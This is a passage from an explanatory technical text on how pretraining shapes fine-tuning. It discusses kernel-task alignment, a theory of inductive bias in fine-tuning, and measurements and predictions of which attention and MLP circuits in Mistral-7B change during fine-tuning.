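With two inputs whose answers are +1 and −1, alignment is 1 if the model treats them as opposites and 0 if it doesn't distinguish them. Nguyen and colleagues pretrained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, making some digits much rarer than others. The more uneven the data, the lower the alignment on rare digits and the longer it took to learn them with reinforcement learning.

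Alignment with the task can also show whether a change in the kernel was useful. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) distinguishes between a kernel that only changes and one that also becomes better aligned with the task. For language models, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same direction, which suggests that training mostly amplifies existing features.

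Pretraining can also affect how willing a network is to use anything new. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked this out for a very simple network that handles each input feature separately. Let $\beta_i$ be the weight that fine-tuning gives feature $i$, and $\beta_i^{\text{pre}}$ the weight it had after pretraining. Among all the solutions that fit the new data, one kind of starting point leads training to the solution with the smallest

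$$\sum_i \frac{\beta_i^2}{|\beta_i^{\text{pre}}|}$$

A weight of 1 then adds a penalty of 0.1 on a feature whose pretrained weight was 10, and 10 on a feature whose pretrained weight was 0.1, so training is strongly biased toward the feature with the larger pretrained weight. With another kind of starting point, the penalty is $\sum_i |\beta_i|$, which treats both features the same, so training picks out a few useful features whether or not pretraining used them. Anguita and colleagues prove that no setting gives the full benefit of both behaviors, although settings in between give some of each.

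Which of these applies depends partly on the relative size of the two layers' weights before pretraining began. In this network, that choice doesn't affect the function pretraining learns, so two models could behave identically after pretraining and still differ in how readily fine-tuning adopts new features. "New" here means previously unused, because the theory is about features the input already contains. It doesn't cover a network that has to compute a feature for the first time.

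Components inherited from pretraining can help a lot, as number embeddings did when GPT-2 Small learned addition, but they aren't always necessary. A two-layer transformer learned four-digit multiplication from random weights. Of the four conditions, the causal evidence is strongest for the training signal, because researchers have changed it while keeping the starting model fixed. The components a model already has are a better guide than the training signal to how much training still has to build.

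The letter-counting experiments are unusual in varying several conditions together. When the shortcut worked on every string, a higher learning rate didn't help, and at that rate earlier practice gave little protection. Once the shortcut failed on enough strings, learning rate and earlier practice mattered a great deal. At least in this task, the data had to rule out the shortcut before the other conditions could help.

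### Which circuits move

How far fine-tuning moves a model's weights is weak evidence of which components take part in a task. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues instead summed the changes in a circuit's connections. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B on two skills and two sets of factual questions, in units of $10^{-5}$.

| Task | Attention moved | MLP layers moved |
|---|---|---|
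| Continuing a repeated pattern | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Facts (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Facts (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Attention changed more than the MLP layers in all four tasks. Part of that gap may arise because the measure is a sum and attention heads have far more connections. Comparing the same kind of component across tasks avoids this problem, and both attention and the MLP layers changed more in skill tasks than in fact tasks.

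This is compatible with the evidence that fine-tuning adds facts to MLP layers, because the measure tracks which components matter, not what they store. If a layer already looks up cities and training adds another city, the layer plays the same role as before and the circuit hardly changes. For the same reason, new content may be present even when the distance is small, and a large distance can't show that the computation is new.

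Increasing the number of examples of one task from 500 to 100,000 barely changed how far the circuits moved, but it did make them more consistent. The correlation between attention circuits from different samples of the data rose from 0.55 to 0.70.

Training other tasks alongside the target increased the movement, especially when they shared components with it. Chen and colleagues call shared components "conflicting", which doesn't mean that the training examples contradict one another. As the share of conflicting components rose from 5.9% to 15.6%, attention distance rose from 1.44 to 1.67. Most of these comparisons also added tasks, which increases movement by itself. Only one comparison swapped a task instead. It raised the share from 12.5% to 15.6%, and distance still rose from 1.56 to 1.67.

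The base model's failure at a task is a better guide to how far fine-tuning moves its attention than to whether fine-tuning constructs a new mechanism. Attention distance averaged 1.64 on three tasks where the model started below 40% accuracy, and 0.98 on three where it started above 70%. It was still 0.97 when the researchers used only questions the model already answered correctly. Accuracy on those tasks then fell by 3 to 7 points, so some of the movement may have been damage.

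### Predicting the mechanism before training

If fine-tuning reuses components that already perform the task, researchers should be able to identify those components in advance. Chen and colleagues identified the 800 components that seemed most important for arithmetic before fine-tuning, then trained only those. This worked no better than training 800 components chosen at random.

Three of the same researchers then tried to predict the later circuit. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, first fine-tune the model very slightly, on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate. This gives a direction of change, $\Delta\theta$, which they extend by a factor $K$ (unrelated to the kernel). They estimate a component's causal effect in the finished model as

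$$E_{\text{after}} \approx E_{\text{before}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\theta_0) + S(\theta_0 + K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

where $S$ is the rate at which the component's effect changes as the weights move. The formula averages this rate at the two ends of the extended path and multiplies it by the path's length.

They compared the 50 components each method ranked highest with the top 50 in a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B.

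| Task | Before tuning | After slight tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 22% | 18% | 28% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 18% | 22% | 36% |
| Naming who receives an object | 20% | 22% | 32% |
| Completing code documentation | 24% | 22% | 28% |

The early direction of training therefore partly predicts where the final mechanism will be, but it misses about two-thirds of the top components. Tasks with near-zero starting accuracy worked best with $K$ between 10 and 80, while tasks the model could already partly do needed a $K$ below 10. This fits the idea that a model needs to change more when it lacks more of the mechanism.

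The researchers found the best ranges for $K$ by comparing their predictions with the fully tuned model, and an automatic method for choosing $K$ also learned from that comparison, so the predictions are not yet true forecasts. A stricter test would fix the rule for choosing $K$ on some tasks and apply it to others, including tasks with answers longer than the single token used here. It would also compare two full fine-tuning runs on different samples of the data. If those runs shared only 40% of their top components, an overlap of 28% to 36% would be close to the best any prediction could achieve.
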